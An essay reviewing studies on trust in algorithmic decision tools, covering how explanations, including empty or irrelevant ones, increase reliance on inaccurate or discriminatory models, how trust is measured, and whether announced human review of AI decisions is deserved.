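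*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, a study from Saarland University by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, had 218 people rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of their suitability, from 0% to 100%. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, affected the estimate.

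Anyone who compared the charts with the CVs could have found the errors. One chart showed an applicant's English as a weakness, although the CV described the applicant as fluent. Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates than participants who did not, although the researchers had expected them to notice such mismatches. When the estimates were accurate, the charts made little difference.

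The charts did not change how much people said they trusted the algorithm, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the problem. But they made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58). Hunsicker and colleagues suggest this feeling may have been enough to make people follow its estimates more closely.

Participants still noticed that something was wrong. Their average trust was 2.97 out of 5 after accurate estimates and 2.53 after inaccurate ones. They departed from inaccurate estimates by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 for accurate ones. But the errors were large, grouped together and always in the same direction, so smaller or scattered errors would probably be harder to notice. The finding about the charts came from an exploratory analysis. Only about 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, although accounting for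 this did not change the main results.

Explanations tend to raise stated trust. A meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much users trusted it. Results were more mixed in a 2026 review of 107 experiments. Many found that explanations raised trust, but some found no effect and a few found that trust fell, especially when the system was not very accurate. A fall in trust may be the right response to an inaccurate system, so an average correlation cannot show whether explanations helped people trust the right systems.

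### Why the measures disagree

Researchers usually measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a system or by observing whether they follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why these measures can give different results. A recruiter may trust a tool highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever assessing its advice. Another may distrust the tool but rely on it because she has no time to read the CVs.

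Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In the Saarland experiment, the correlation between trusting the algorithm and staying close to its estimates was stronger, at about 0.5. Even so, the charts changed people's behaviour but not their stated trust.

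Questionnaires also differ from one another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. One researcher might ask whether a system seems competent, another might ask whether people would use it again, and both could report the answers as trust.

People may follow an AI's advice because they have nothing else to go on, so their behaviour alone does not show whether they trust it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give a single value that would have changed the output, with ones that give a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased how often people relied on the AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the cases, because even people without explanations then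 followed the AI most of the time. Officials in a benefits office could likewise agree with an AI often only because they lack the information to disagree.

Trust may also discourage checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI that gave a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanation slightly more often and the evidence slightly less often. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which is a good attitude for a reviewer. But reading the evidence may instead have given people reasons to distrust the AI.

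A better measure is appropriate reliance, which researchers can assess only if they know which advice was right. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis kept only 22 papers that measured it objectively, and 20 of these tested novices. The methods tested, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven papers, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Empty and irrelevant explanations

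In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations could raise trust in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group received no explanations, and another received real ones, such as how the app used age and weight to calculate calorie needs. A third received empty ones, such as that the app needed these details because the algorithm required them.

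| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people per group, all with a background in IT, the difference between eight and six means little. But the gap between no explanation and an empty one is large even for an experiment this small. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether trust rose because of what the explanation said or because people were given any reason at all.

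A provider is more likely to mislead people with facts that are true but irrelevant. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most graduates pass, predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive without that comparison.

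The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features and short profiles of similar candidates.

The people who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least did. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

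The model was deliberately extreme and the sample was small. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the model's overall bias, although people with more information rated it as fairer on race. Still, the result matters for disclosure rules such as Article 13 of the AI Act, which does not always require performance figures for specific groups. A provider could disclose a lot of accurate information but leave out the comparison a reviewer most needs.

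Poor explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, and fewer of those given bogus explanations followed the AI. Many people have opinions about pop songs, which may make them harder to persuade than someone assessing an unfamiliar exam candidate.

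The content of an explanation can also help if it gives people something to check, as the heatmaps on circuit boards did. In a question-answering experiment described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%.

### How people react to a human reviewer

Applicants and claimants rarely see the system at work, so they have to judge it by what the organisation tells them. In-Mind reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. People expect the human to consider their circumstances, show empathy, explain the decision and answer for mistakes, and they think a human would be easier to persuade.

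University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment on permit applications in which respondents seemed to care more about cost and accuracy than about human involvement. More human involvement tended to increase acceptance but had less effect on perceived fairness. An appeals system increased both. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's bad features. For parking permits, respondents preferred to limit human input when officials would have had a lot of discretion.

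The right to contest a decision also seems to matter more than human oversight in lending. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations, human oversight and contestability in a loan scenario. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), contestability made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. An applicant can use a right to contest herself, but she may never meet the person who reviews her case.

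Who the reviewer is also matters. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of decision-makers affected how able and honest they seemed, which in turn affected how fair people thought the process was. An applicant who is told only that "a member of our team reviewed your application" learns very little about the reviewer's ability or honesty.

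The option to appeal to a human may not be enough to make welfare claimants trust AI decisions. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which researchers told some participants they could appeal an AI's welfare decision to human administrators. This raised trust slightly but did little to change their basic view of using AI. In the British part of the study, people who did not receive benefits were especially bad at guessing what recipients thought, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that wants to know whether claimants trust a system should therefore ask claimants rather than the general public.

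Survey answers can also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking about AI first made respondents more critical of human recruiters. Those who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate became less concerned about discrimination by AI. People asked whether they would prefer a human reviewer may therefore answer differently if the previous question was about human prejudice.

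Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a decision, so it is a weak guide to whether human review helps someone accept a real refusal. An applicant who has been refused a loan may care less about who reviewed the decision than about whether the bank will reverse it.

### When announced review misleads

In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatment. One follows DocBot automatically, while doctors at the other review its plans. DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, and doctors working alone diagnose 80% correctly. Many patients would trust the hospital where doctors review the plans more.

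They could easily be wrong. Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients, so DocBot makes 100 wrong diagnoses. If the reviewing doctors correct 40 of these but make 60 of the 900 correct ones wrong, their hospital ends up with 120 wrong diagnoses. To match DocBot alone, the doctors would have to be nine times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one, even if every change to a wrong diagnosis corrected it.

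Patients may also assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's reasons or overrule it, when she can do neither. The second hospital could create this impression with a true statement, "a doctor reviews every treatment plan." In-Mind calls the resulting trust unwarranted and warns that it can help a system spread without improving it. Green similarly argues that human oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate.

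The risk is real but shouldn't be exaggerated, since the permit and welfare studies suggest that adding a human reviewer often changes opinions only modestly. Reviewers can also catch errors, as the radiologists did when they found lesions the AI had missed.

### What review offers besides accuracy

Human review may be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. An In-Mind article criticises the AI Act for focusing on risk and overlooking other benefits of human involvement, such as transparency and the chance to contest a decision.

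The argument from dignity is that someone who could lose her income should be able to make her case to a person who understands what that loss would mean for her. She may value this even if the decision stays the same. The argument from accountability is that a court or an elected council can ask an official to defend a decision, while nobody can usefully question a program about its responsibilities.

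Interviews with affected people support some of this. Yurrita and co-authors asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would want from human intervention in algorithmic decisions. The participants wanted help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible.

These benefits have to be weighed against any loss of accuracy. In the hospital example, review gave 20 more patients a wrong diagnosis. Most patients would probably prefer DocBot's diagnosis with a doctor available to explain it and listen to objections. A benefit claim is different because the claimant may know facts that the agency lacks, so hearing her could make the decision more accurate as well as more respectful. Offering a hearing to everyone who objects also gives officials fewer chances to overturn correct decisions than reviewing every case.

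A formal sign-off does little for dignity or accountability. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits did not know why the model had picked a family, so they could not have told the parents. An official who approves 300 outputs a day can take the blame for one of them but probably cannot explain it. Dignity and accountability are therefore reasons to give reviewing officials time to listen and the power to act. Even then, a claimant who trusts the agency to hear her has no extra reason to believe its risk score is accurate.

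### How to tell whether trust is deserved

If trust is deserved, it should fall when the system gets worse. Stated trust did fall in the Saarland experiment, although the charts made people less resistant to the wrong estimates. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people rated the discriminatory version of hiring and bail algorithms worse than all the others on trust, fairness and objectivity, and supported it less. These participants were told what kind of algorithm it was, while those in Correll and colleagues' bar exam experiment had to discover the discrimination for themselves.

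Researchers could test trust in human review in the same way. They could tell one group of applicants that officials spend 20 minutes on each file and phone the applicant, a second group that officials spend one minute and phone nobody, and a third group only that "a person reviews every decision". If officials actually spent one minute on each file and phoned nobody, but the third group trusted the process as much as the first, the short notice would be creating undeserved trust.

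The agency would also need to compare the errors left after review with those the system made alone to justify trust in accuracy. Trust in the hearing would require different figures, such as how many people objected, how many received a reply that addressed their objection, and how many decisions changed. Someone outside the agency would also have to read a sample of the files, because the number of changes alone would not show whether anyone had listened.
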